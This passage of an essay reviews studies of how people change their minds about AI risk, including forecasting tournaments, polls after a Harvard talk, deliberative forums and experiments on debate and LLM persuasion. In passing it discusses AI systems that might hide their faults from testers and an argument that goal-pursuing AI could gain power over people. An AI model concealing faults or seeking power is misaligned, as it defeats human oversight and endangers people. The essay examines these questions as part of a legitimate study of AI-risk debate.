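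Their answers in 2023 suggest this should hardly change their minds. The median sceptic expected to put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 per cent if AI solved such a problem and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The median concerned participant expected to put it at 20 per cent if AI did and 23.75 per cent if it didn't. Both groups apparently saw mathematical ability as weak evidence about whether AI would turn on people.

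This is a chance to check whether people can predict how they will react to news, as all these calculations assume. A participant who wrote "no change" during a ten-minute exercise in 2023 may feel differently after watching AI prove the Riemann hypothesis. McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing people's predicted updates with their real ones as questions resolve from 2030, but researchers could ask participants about this one now.

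### What happens when opponents run a study together

Unlike forecasters, who have to wait for an answer, scientists can often run a study to get one. In psychology and economics, researchers with clashing theories sometimes design a study together, using methods they agree beforehand are fair. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes the experiences of 29 scholars who had done this in 13 projects. Only about a third reported that anyone's beliefs had clearly changed, and the largest group said the answer was complicated.

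Many of the people who gave complicated answers had learned when each theory holds. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider." Some found mistakes that no conversation would have exposed. One team discovered that its choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction with the other side's model.

None of the 29 respondents said the results had favoured their opponent, though, and five thought their opponent should have changed their mind more. Some of the five may be right, but if opponents won about as often as respondents did, at least a few respondents should have reported losing. Those who lost may have been less willing to answer the survey, or people may see their own side as the winner even in a study they helped to design.

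Most of the scholars found the process harder than ordinary research, but 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. They recommended choosing opponents carefully, writing down predictions in advance and appointing a neutral arbiter. These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because the researchers contacted 87 people and heard from nobody who had given up partway. One of the three researchers, Philip Tetlock, also worked on the 2023 AI study and has long promoted this kind of collaboration.

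People who disagree about AI risk should look for parts of the dispute that they can test now. Ines and Piotr's trial with planted faults tests one such part. They could agree beforehand on what share of the faults the testers must find for Ines to become less worried. Setting that share honestly is much harder once they know the results.

### Two rival camps write down what they share

Two influential and very different accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025: *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, and *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up dramatically.

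That July, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), with eleven points of agreement. Many of these concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply.

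| Subject | What both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI ability | AI may outscore experts on nearly all existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about real work |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or take much longer |
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, and nothing would be normal if it came within a decade | Whether laboratories can build it without slow feedback from the real world |
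| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether automation would cause an explosion in ability or run into bottlenecks |

They also agreed on policy. Both camps want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government, and neither would let today's AI control critical systems. A government could act on these points without knowing which camp is right.

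The joint essay identifies common ground without offering a compromise. Two months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had explained in part of their guide why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and in the joint essay the two camps say they still disagree "wildly" about the long run. They are in the same position as the worried and unworried forecasters in the tournament, whose short-run predictions were too alike to show who was right about the long run.

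Both camps can also be wrong about the same thing. They agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 make that prediction look too cautious, although people can argue about how independent the AI was and whether mathematics counts as science.

### Have the authors moved since?

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already pushed back their forecasts by the time of the joint essay. When the scenario came out, their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. Seven months later, Asterisk gave them as 2030, 2035 and 2033. The change brought them a little closer to their opponents, but they attributed it to events and a better forecasting model, not to their opponents' arguments.

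Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their conclusion. In 2025 they said they didn't discuss self-improving AI much because they expected outside bottlenecks to stop it from leading to superintelligence. In their November 2026 article with Bommasani, they take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence and still expect people and organisations to set the pace.

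Narayanan also said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. That period is almost over, and people could still argue about whether today's AI agents qualify. Sabien's second step is meant to prevent such disputes, and a list of fifty errands with a required success rate would have settled this one by now.

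A reader of the joint essay asked both camps what evidence in the next two or three years would do most to change their minds. Both camps had said they were working on measurements to tell the two futures apart, but the essay didn't include any. It does, however, contain a good candidate for a double crux. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks to prevent this, but concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself. If full automation arrived and progress stayed gradual, that would be strong evidence against the *AI 2027* view.

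Researchers have started to break this question into smaller ones. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters for predictions, to find out where they disagree most about what tests of AI's research ability would mean. A pilot with 18 people can't settle the matter. But if both camps made such predictions before the test results came in, it would be harder for either to decide afterwards that it had expected the results all along.

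## Do audiences change their views after hearing arguments about AI risk?

The forecasters who spent weeks or months arguing with each other mostly had firm views on AI before they began. But many people who go to a talk or read an article about AI risk have never thought about it much and have no public position to defend. They should find it easier to change their minds, though their new views could be worse than their old ones.

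### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the title is superintelligence. Soares made his case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

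*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, covers an anonymous poll taken before and after the event. People estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Kestin and Soares could match the two answers of 89 people. Of these, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

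| How much they had heard about the topic before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the 15 people who had heard a little changed their answer, and all nine went up. If each had been equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 512. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answer. Both went down, but that would happen by chance one time in four, so there is little reason to think the talk reassured experts in general.

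These newcomers were not typical of people who know little about AI risk, because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. Another 40 people answered the first poll but couldn't be matched to a second one. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average overstates the talk's effect.

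Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument may have underestimated how much they had known beforehand, while people who heard nothing new may have overestimated it. This could explain part of the pattern in the table.

The study had no control group. That matters less here than it did for the forecasters, since the news can't have changed much in an hour. But people answered the same question again right after hearing a speaker who plainly hoped for a higher number, and some may have raised their answers to please him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and say that anonymity only partly protects against it.

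Soares was also testing his own persuasiveness. He couldn't easily have biased a count of who moved up or down, but he and Kestin chose the questions and interpreted the answers, and one of their interpretations is doubtful.

### Why feeling surer is no sign of better judgement

The audience became more confident as well as more worried. People's average confidence in the probability they had just given rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17 to 28 per cent. Confidence rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had heard only a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they interpret as a sign of greater clarity.

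Feeling surer could equally be a sign of having heard a clear speaker. Suppose two audiences both start out putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent. One hears Soares and goes to 70, the other hears an equally good sceptic and goes to 30, and both leave feeling surer. We can score each audience by the square of the gap between its forecast and what happens, counting a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0, so a lower score is better. Both started with a score of 0.25. Whatever happens, one will now score 0.09 and the other 0.49, an average of 0.29, so together they have become less accurate even though both feel surer.

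If Soares is right, his audience's views have become more accurate, but their confidence doesn't show that he is right. Learning about a hard question can also make a sensible person less sure. A newcomer who learned that well-informed people's estimates of P(doom) differ a hundredfold would have good reason to be less confident, whether their own estimate rose or fell.

### What happens when readers also see the counterarguments

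In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of the research group AI Impacts tested how people respond to reading a short argument, with no speaker or audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Grace and Young call the study "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking. Unlike the Harvard study, however, it included written counterarguments for some people and a dummy argument for some.

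Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humans developed it, would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

The arguments came from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Grace and Young. One is roughly that people will build AI systems that pursue goals of their own accord, and won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. In this argument, the systems will be capable enough to gain the power to achieve their goals, so they will control the future and steer it away from what is good for people. One listed counterargument is that it's unclear whether AI would tend to have bad goals.

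In Grace and Young's first poll, people mostly lowered their P(doom) after reading an argument for worrying about AI risk, even though they often called the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled Grace and Young until they suspected that the counterarguments printed below each argument were the cause. When they removed the counterarguments, people's estimates rose on the whole after reading.

| What people read | People | Moved up | Moved down | Unchanged |
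|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with counterarguments | 40 | 17.5% | 52.5% | 30% |
| An argument alone (main poll) | about 500 | 20% | 15% | 65% |

The share who moved up is almost the same in both rows, so the counterarguments seem to have lowered the estimates of people who would otherwise have left them unchanged. The group had only 40 people, but 21 moved down and seven moved up, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance only about one time in 80. The comparison is still loose, because Grace and Young changed the text between polls and did not assign the two versions at random.

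A reader of the post found it embarrassing, as a human, that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically, but the reversal may be reasonable. Someone who puts P(doom) at 26 per cent because they assume experts have a strong case should lower that estimate if the case turns out weaker than they assumed, even if they still find it fairly good. The same reader suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would make the text more like a real exchange and show whether people simply follow whoever speaks last.

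Even without counterarguments, the average P(doom) rose by only about 1.3 per cent (apparently percentage points), compared with 6 points at Harvard.

The dummy argument claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music, although its introduction presented it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last for raising P(doom) but third for being compelling. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell arguments from noise. But a commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* points out that it's a pretty good argument about music, so people could honestly call it compelling. If so, the word "compelling" was ambiguous, and the change in P(doom) is the better measure.

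The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people constantly use it in public. Its example of an expert estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent. Respondents' initial estimates had a mean of 24 per cent and a median of 11, so for most of them the expert figure was a reason to worry less. Before quoting experts to alarm an audience, it helps to know what the audience already thinks.

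### How the answer box changes the answer

Grace and Young collected the probabilities with a text box, a slider, or buttons that each covered a range. People who used buttons gave substantially lower first answers. Young attributes this to two of the buttons, "<1%" and "1–5%", which made low numbers more noticeable and perhaps more socially acceptable. People who used the slider changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice without remembering the number.

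Buttons that each cover a range of answers also distort the size of a change. Suppose one button covers 1 to 5 per cent and the next covers 5 to 25. Suppose also that the researchers count each answer as roughly the geometric mean of the ends of its range, as Grace and Young did. The table shows how much the views of three hypothetical people would appear to have changed.

| What the person thinks, before and after | Text box | Slider | Buttons |
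|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, then still 12% | No change | A few points up or down | No change |
| 6%, then 24% | Up 18 points | Up about 18 points | No change |
| 4%, then 6% | Up 2 points | Up or down a little | Up about 9 points |

When people choose a range by pressing a button, someone whose estimate quadrupled can seem not to have moved, while someone who moved by two points can seem strongly affected. The Harvard poll also used ranges. A listener who went from 39 to 41 per cent would be recorded as rising 20 points, and one who went from 41 to 59 as unchanged. The 61 per cent who stayed in the same range may therefore include people who changed their minds quite a lot.

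A crude scale can't explain why the newcomers at Harvard all moved in the same direction, since it would hide or exaggerate falls as well as rises. But the 6 points at Harvard and the 1.3 in the poll are on different scales, so the ratio between them doesn't measure the advantage of a live speaker over a page of text.

### A weekend of discussion

Some organisers give ordinary people much more time and information than an hour-long event or a single page allows. In a Deliberative Poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, a representative sample of the public answers a survey and receives briefing materials with arguments for and against several proposals. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without taking part. The discussions are close to a dialogue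 because nobody has to win, while the expert panels add some of the open disagreement of a debate.

Over a weekend in October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a community forum on how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in four countries. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four. The largest rise was in Spain, from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent. The share went from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States, from 56.4 to 61 in Germany and from 77.6 to 81.7 in Brazil.

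The researchers compared the control group with the participants only on the policy proposals, so it doesn't help explain this change. One possible cause is that some participants tried a chatbot between the two surveys. The share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something like it rose from 59.5 to 71.3 per cent, and it rose in the other countries too.

Meta makes chatbots and chose the countries, so it's fair to ask whether the weekend worked as an advertisement. But an advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, and participants apparently learned about a fault in chatbots even as they came to like the technology more. The survey statement about chatbots that gained the most support was that they replicate the biases in their training data. Agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

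After discussion, chatbot users and non-users mostly moved closer together. In the United States, users had been 20 to 30 points more favourable to letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, and that gap narrowed slightly. But careful discussion can also show people that they disagree more than they had realised. In Spain, the two groups moved apart over whether chatbots may be offensive. In Brazil, non-users withdrew support for chatbots that give offence after warning the user, which opened the widest gap between the groups there.

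The lab's next forum with Meta, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It had around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants in several of the countries came to see AI as considerably more beneficial. Participants also understood some facts about AI better, although technical points, such as why AI produces false statements, remained hard. Because questions about those facts have right answers, the improvement is some evidence that participants' beliefs became more accurate. Neither a P(doom) nor a confidence rating can provide such evidence.

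The Harvard audience became more worried and the forum participants became more positive. These results are compatible, because a person can think both that AI does a lot of good now and that superintelligence would probably be a disaster. Each group also moved in the direction one would expect from its topic, since the Harvard audience had been talking about extinction and the forum participants about useful products.

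Later exercises have stayed with near-term questions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event in which 202 people across the United States discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them with safeguards such as a chance to approve each action. Citizens' assemblies usually aim more to make recommendations than to measure opinion. EPFL describes a 2025 assembly in Switzerland where 40 people spent four days on AI and produced 20 proposals.

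The method would work well for P(doom). Organisers could recruit a random sample, have speakers from both camps answer the same questions, and ask a control group for its probabilities too. That would remove two of the main weaknesses of the Harvard study, its self-selected audience and its lack of a control group.

### Messages that get people to act

Campaigners often test arguments about AI to see which ones move people to act, rather than which ones change their views. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would make people do something about AI risk, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they tested these on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw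 four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth out of six.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six would have moved people to act. It tested which messages people found "compelling", a word the music argument has already shown to be ambiguous, rather than whether they would sign anything. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advocate on AI and other issues. Their test also took place eleven months before Coxon's resignation post brought talk of extinction to a far larger public, and people may respond differently now.

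Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers that have no link to their own lives. The ranking fits these explanations but doesn't test them. AI Impacts found something similar when it measured P(doom) instead. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, and they did better than arguments about AI as a rival species. Perhaps people more readily believe in dangers that resemble ones they already know.

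A campaigner could follow this advice and succeed without improving anyone's understanding of extinction risk. Suppose Ines wants Piotr to sign a petition for stricter AI testing, but they disagree about whether a capable system would hide its faults. Piotr already expects AI to change most jobs, so he might sign if she talks about jobs instead. They would still have learned nothing about the question they disagree on.

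That isn't necessarily dishonest. Stricter testing might protect both workers and humanity, and members of a coalition don't need to share the same reasons. But a framing that improves a conversation serves a different purpose. When Fisher's group asked people to learn as much as they could from each other, the instruction changed the purpose of the conversation but not its subject. To judge that kind of framing, researchers need to know whether the two people understood each other or learned something true, which a petition doesn't measure.

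### Why newcomers move more

Newcomers have more to learn than experts, who have already heard many of the arguments. Suppose an argument should double the odds anyone gives to catastrophe. A newcomer who starts at 50 per cent should move to 67 per cent after hearing it. An expert who heard it years ago has already doubled their odds and should not change their estimate again. The forecasters in the 2023 collaboration knew most of each other's arguments by the end, and many had known the main ones at the start. So even if they were no more stubborn than newcomers at a talk, they could barely change their views while the newcomers changed theirs a lot.

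Part of the Harvard results doesn't fit this account. If Soares's arguments permanently raised P(doom), people who already knew them should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. But familiarity had no clear link with people's estimates before the event, and by the end of the evening the people who knew least were the most worried.

One possible reason is that people who have followed the subject for years have also heard the sceptics' arguments, while the newcomers had heard mainly one side. Kestin did put objections to Soares, but Soares answered them and no sceptic was there to reply. Two other results give this explanation some support. AI Impacts' readers lowered their estimates of the risk when they saw both sides. The Toronto audience heard both sides argued strongly, and its vote moved by only three points, although that small net change could hide a lot of switching.

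The newcomers may also have been unusually anxious, or the setting may have caused part of their change. After an hour with a fluent speaker and an approving crowd, someone may not want to be the only one who seems unconcerned. Committed participants feel pressure too, but theirs is to stick to what they have already said in public.

Evidence from other subjects suggests that information accounts for much of the change in people's views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, links changes of opinion to people taking up well-reasoned arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines conversations in which a chatbot disputes conspiracy theories. The chatbot's effect on people's beliefs largely persisted unless the researchers removed the facts, even when they told people that it would try to persuade them. But arguments about superintelligence are seldom as easy to check as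 claims about a conspiracy, so a listener in that Harvard hall had to rely more on how convincing the speaker seemed.

Being influenced by other people is sometimes reasonable. If a roomful of thoughtful strangers finds an argument convincing, that is a little evidence that it's good, as long as they weren't all taking cues from each other.

Kestin and Soares put a recording of the event online, which would make the two influences easier to separate. Researchers could show it to randomly chosen people at home, show others an equally long talk by a sceptic, and ask everyone for their P(doom) that day and again six months later. People watching at home have no crowd to please, and few would still be deferring to Soares after six months.

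## When does adversarial argument work better than dialogue?

AI Impacts' readers became less worried once they saw the counterarguments, but few people look for the best case against their own view. The simplest argument for debate is that an opponent will present that case without being asked. Two cognitive scientists have built a theory of reasoning around this idea.

### Why people may reason better with an opponent

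Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), argue that reasoning evolved mainly to produce arguments that persuade others and to judge the arguments others produce. People usually assume that it exists to help each person reach the truth. Listeners need to avoid being deceived without missing useful information from people they don't already trust. Arguments help because listeners can check them without trusting the person who makes them.

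The theory gives a new explanation of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. This habit is a fault in someone thinking alone but useful in an advocate. Suppose Ines collects every reason to expect AI systems to hide their faults, and Piotr collects every reason to expect the faults to show. If each then checks the other's list, they will cover more ground than if both had tried to be impartial. *Natural born arguers* also points out that anticipating objections is hard work. People can start with weak arguments because an opponent will raise the objections that matter.

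Adversarial argument works only if people judge arguments more fairly than they produce them. Mercier and Sperber think people generally do, but they also cite research on politics in which the most knowledgeable people were the most likely to harden their views after reading the other side's arguments, because they could find more flaws in them. This suggests that experts who have argued about AI for ten years may react the same way.

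Mercier and Sperber expect argument to produce good results among "people who disagree but have a common interest in the truth". When everyone in a group already agrees, each person adds reasons for the same view, nobody checks those reasons, and the group becomes more extreme. In *Reasoning and Argumentation*, Mercier (2025) similarly says that groups do better when their members are open-minded but somewhat adversarial.

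### The four-card problem

Claims about how reasoning evolved are hard to test, but the theory also predicts that people who reason badly alone will do much better when they argue with others. Psychologists have often tested this with the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back.

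The right answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule, whatever is on the other side.

Only about one person in ten solves this problem alone. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, list three experiments in which 9, 9 and 20 per cent of individuals found the answer, compared with 70, 50 and 63 per cent of groups. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that most people, including specialists, expect discussion to help less than it does.

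Mercier and Sperber report that in the groups' transcripts, most people changed their answer only after someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so the groups weren't just deferring to their cleverest member. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave individuals arguments against their answers to similar problems, and many switched to the correct answer.

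Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins": one member with the right answer can convince the rest. But this can't fully explain a 70 per cent success rate. If one person in ten knows the answer, a random group of five has only a 41 per cent chance of including someone who does (1 − 0.9⁵). Some groups must have worked out an answer that no member had at the start. One person might notice that the 4 is useless while another sees that the 7 matters.

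Wanting to refute a claim can help people test it, even when they work alone. Mercier and Sperber describe a version of the task in which the rule was a stereotype about a group of people. Members of the group who wanted to disprove a negative stereotype chose the right cards more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for everyone else. A sceptic who wants to refute an argument for AI doom may therefore be the best person to test it.

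All this is strong evidence for exchanging arguments, but much weaker evidence that debate is better than dialogue. The experiments compared groups with people working alone, and the groups usually had to agree on one answer, so nobody gained by winning the argument for a wrong answer. *Natural born arguers* calls argument "essentially cooperative".

The best evidence for real competition comes from *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, in which people worked on the card problem through auctions where their interests conflicted. They learned as much as people in ordinary groups. The researchers attribute this to pooled information and feedback from payoffs, but two people arguing about extinction by 2100 will get no such feedback.

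Discussion also helps less when the right answer is harder to demonstrate. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed logically. Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers and individuals 5.70. But on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, groups did worse, averaging 0.99 correct answers to individuals' 1.22. A group that already believes a conclusion may talk itself into accepting a bad argument for it.

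Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), found that when only one member of a group had judged an argument correctly beforehand, the group got it right just 27 per cent of the time. When the arguments were about abortion, majority rule predicted the groups' answers better than the assumption that one correct member is enough. About 92 per cent of those students supported abortion rights, which left many groups with little disagreement. Still, arguments about AI risk seem closer to the ones about abortion than to the card problem, because nobody can settle them by turning over a card.

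### Real dissenters and pretend ones

If disagreement makes groups think harder, it should help even when nobody in the group is right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* by having groups of three choose among four job candidates, a task much like the one Risen's team used.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
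|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement more than tripled the success rate of groups whose members were all wrong at first, although only two groups in the first row succeeded. Groups that disagreed talked for about 70 per cent longer and mentioned 71 per cent of the available information, compared with 54 per cent in groups that agreed. A 1985 experiment with a similar task had found no benefit from disagreement, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues more carefully controlled who disagreed with whom.

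This is consistent with the finding that pairs hired better when Risen's group asked them for a dialogue than when it asked them to debate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues varied whether people disagreed, while Risen's group varied what they were trying to do. Disagreement gives people a reason to keep talking, but if they also want to win, they have a reason to withhold facts that help the other side. So people who disagree and aren't trying to win should do best.

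An organisation where everyone agrees can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues the other side whatever they believe. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two others agreed. In some versions, another person argued for high compensation, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance, so they were the same in both cases.

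Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in their earlier work, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In their new study, people produced more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing any of three kinds of devil's advocate. One kind believed the view they were told to argue, so playing the role seems to weaken the effect of dissent even when the person means it. Nemeth said in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

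A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissenter at all. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which such techniques improved group decisions, though perhaps only because they gave the discussion more structure. But if everyone on an AI company's safety team expects catastrophe, the company would probably learn more from inviting a real sceptic than from asking a colleague to play one. The Toronto debate had the advantage of real disagreement, if Byrnes is right that all four speakers mostly meant what they said.

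Open criticism doesn't have to spoil a group's work. For *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity*, Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues asked groups of five women at Berkeley for ways to reduce traffic. Groups told to debate and criticise each other's ideas came up with more ideas than groups given no special instructions. They also came up with slightly more than groups told not to criticise, but that difference could easily have been chance.

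But the setting seems to matter. *Cooperative Criticism* proposes that when people see themselves as cooperating, they take criticism well and it makes them more creative without causing conflict. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers concluded that groups should ban criticism in competitive settings. So Ines can probably be blunter with Piotr in private, where both want to solve the problem, than on a stage where one of them has to lose.

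### Can people be argued out of a belief?

Deliberate persuasion can work, although Risen's debaters failed to persuade each other. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject. Each person rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and then exchanged messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue against the belief with facts and evidence.

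Average confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12 per cent, from roughly 85 to 75. Confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points. Most of the people who believed a conspiracy theory became less sure of it but didn't give it up.

The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. This made no detectable difference, even though many people in the second group wrote about their partner as a human. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, as *Just the Facts* also found. They think a human expert with the same facts and calm manner could be as persuasive, but that few people could find all the facts quickly enough.

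An earlier experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), used a format much closer to a formal debate. In it, 900 people argued online for about ten minutes over questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either a human or GPT-4, and the researchers assigned the sides at random. Some opponents also received the person's age, gender, education, politics and a few other details.

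GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a human. On the topics where opinions were strongest, its advantage with the details was not statistically clear.

In all the other conditions, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Human debaters therefore mostly failed to persuade each other here too, and may have persuaded themselves, as the competitive debaters in Schwardmann's study did.

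GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is weak evidence about the AI models of late 2026. The task in the later experiments with conspiracy theories was also harder, because people were defending their own beliefs rather than positions a researcher had assigned.

Judged by its goal, the model was debating in all these exchanges, since the researchers had told it to change the other person's mind. But the conspiracy conversations also had an element of dialogue. Participants first explained their belief, the model restated it, and the researchers excluded anyone who said the restatement was inaccurate. The model then responded to each remaining participant's own version of the belief rather than a general one. This is close to persuasion in Walton's demanding sense.

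Persuasion often fails when two people are each trying to win, but it can succeed when one has relevant facts and the other can give ground in private. In disagreements about AI risk, privacy is easy to arrange, but relevant facts are harder to find because the main dispute is about systems that don't exist yet. An AI model could explain instrumental convergence to Piotr if he had never heard of it, but it has no evidence from 2100 to show him.

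Being persuasive is also no sign of being right. In Salvi's experiment, the model argued for a randomly assigned side. People who let a persuasive AI set their P(doom) could end up at 1 per cent or 50 per cent, depending on the AI's instructions.

### Objections to dialogue about AI risk

Some people who are worried about AI want more public debate. Conjecture, an AI safety company where most of the staff expected advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, made a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. It argued that public debates filter out weak arguments and force people to stay consistent over time or change their minds given new evidence. Conjecture had previously published technical discussions in which its staff and other alignment researchers looked for the cruxes of their disagreements, but it now wanted a much broader conversation because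 AI risk was becoming mainstream.

In its offer to debate, Conjecture gave priority to opponents with a large following or a prominent position, which makes sense for reaching the public but less for finding the best counterargument. A commenter disappointed by the offer replied that public debates "very rarely converge towards truth" because many things sound good on stage but fail under careful analysis.

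Even if the commenter is right about debate, courtesy in dialogue can protect weak arguments. Someone who wants a pleasant conversation may let a bad premise pass, and Fisher's experiments suggest that people who are trying to learn become less inclined to think that one side must be wrong. But people can be courteous and still ask hard questions, as Pascal did in the 2023 forecasting study. In a review of how groups reason well, Moshman stresses respect for reasons as well as for people. A moderator could also end each session by asking both people to name the weakest step in the other's case.

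Companies with money at stake may also use talks to delay. A company that sells AI systems while discussions continue has little reason to finish them, and it can cite them as proof that it takes the risk seriously. A government therefore has good reason not to wait for everyone to understand each other before it acts. Stalling is a weak reason to prefer debate, though, since a company can also debate for years and can hire excellent speakers. A deadline does more to prevent stalling than a change of format. If the company's interests are the obstacle, the government needs a negotiation or a law.

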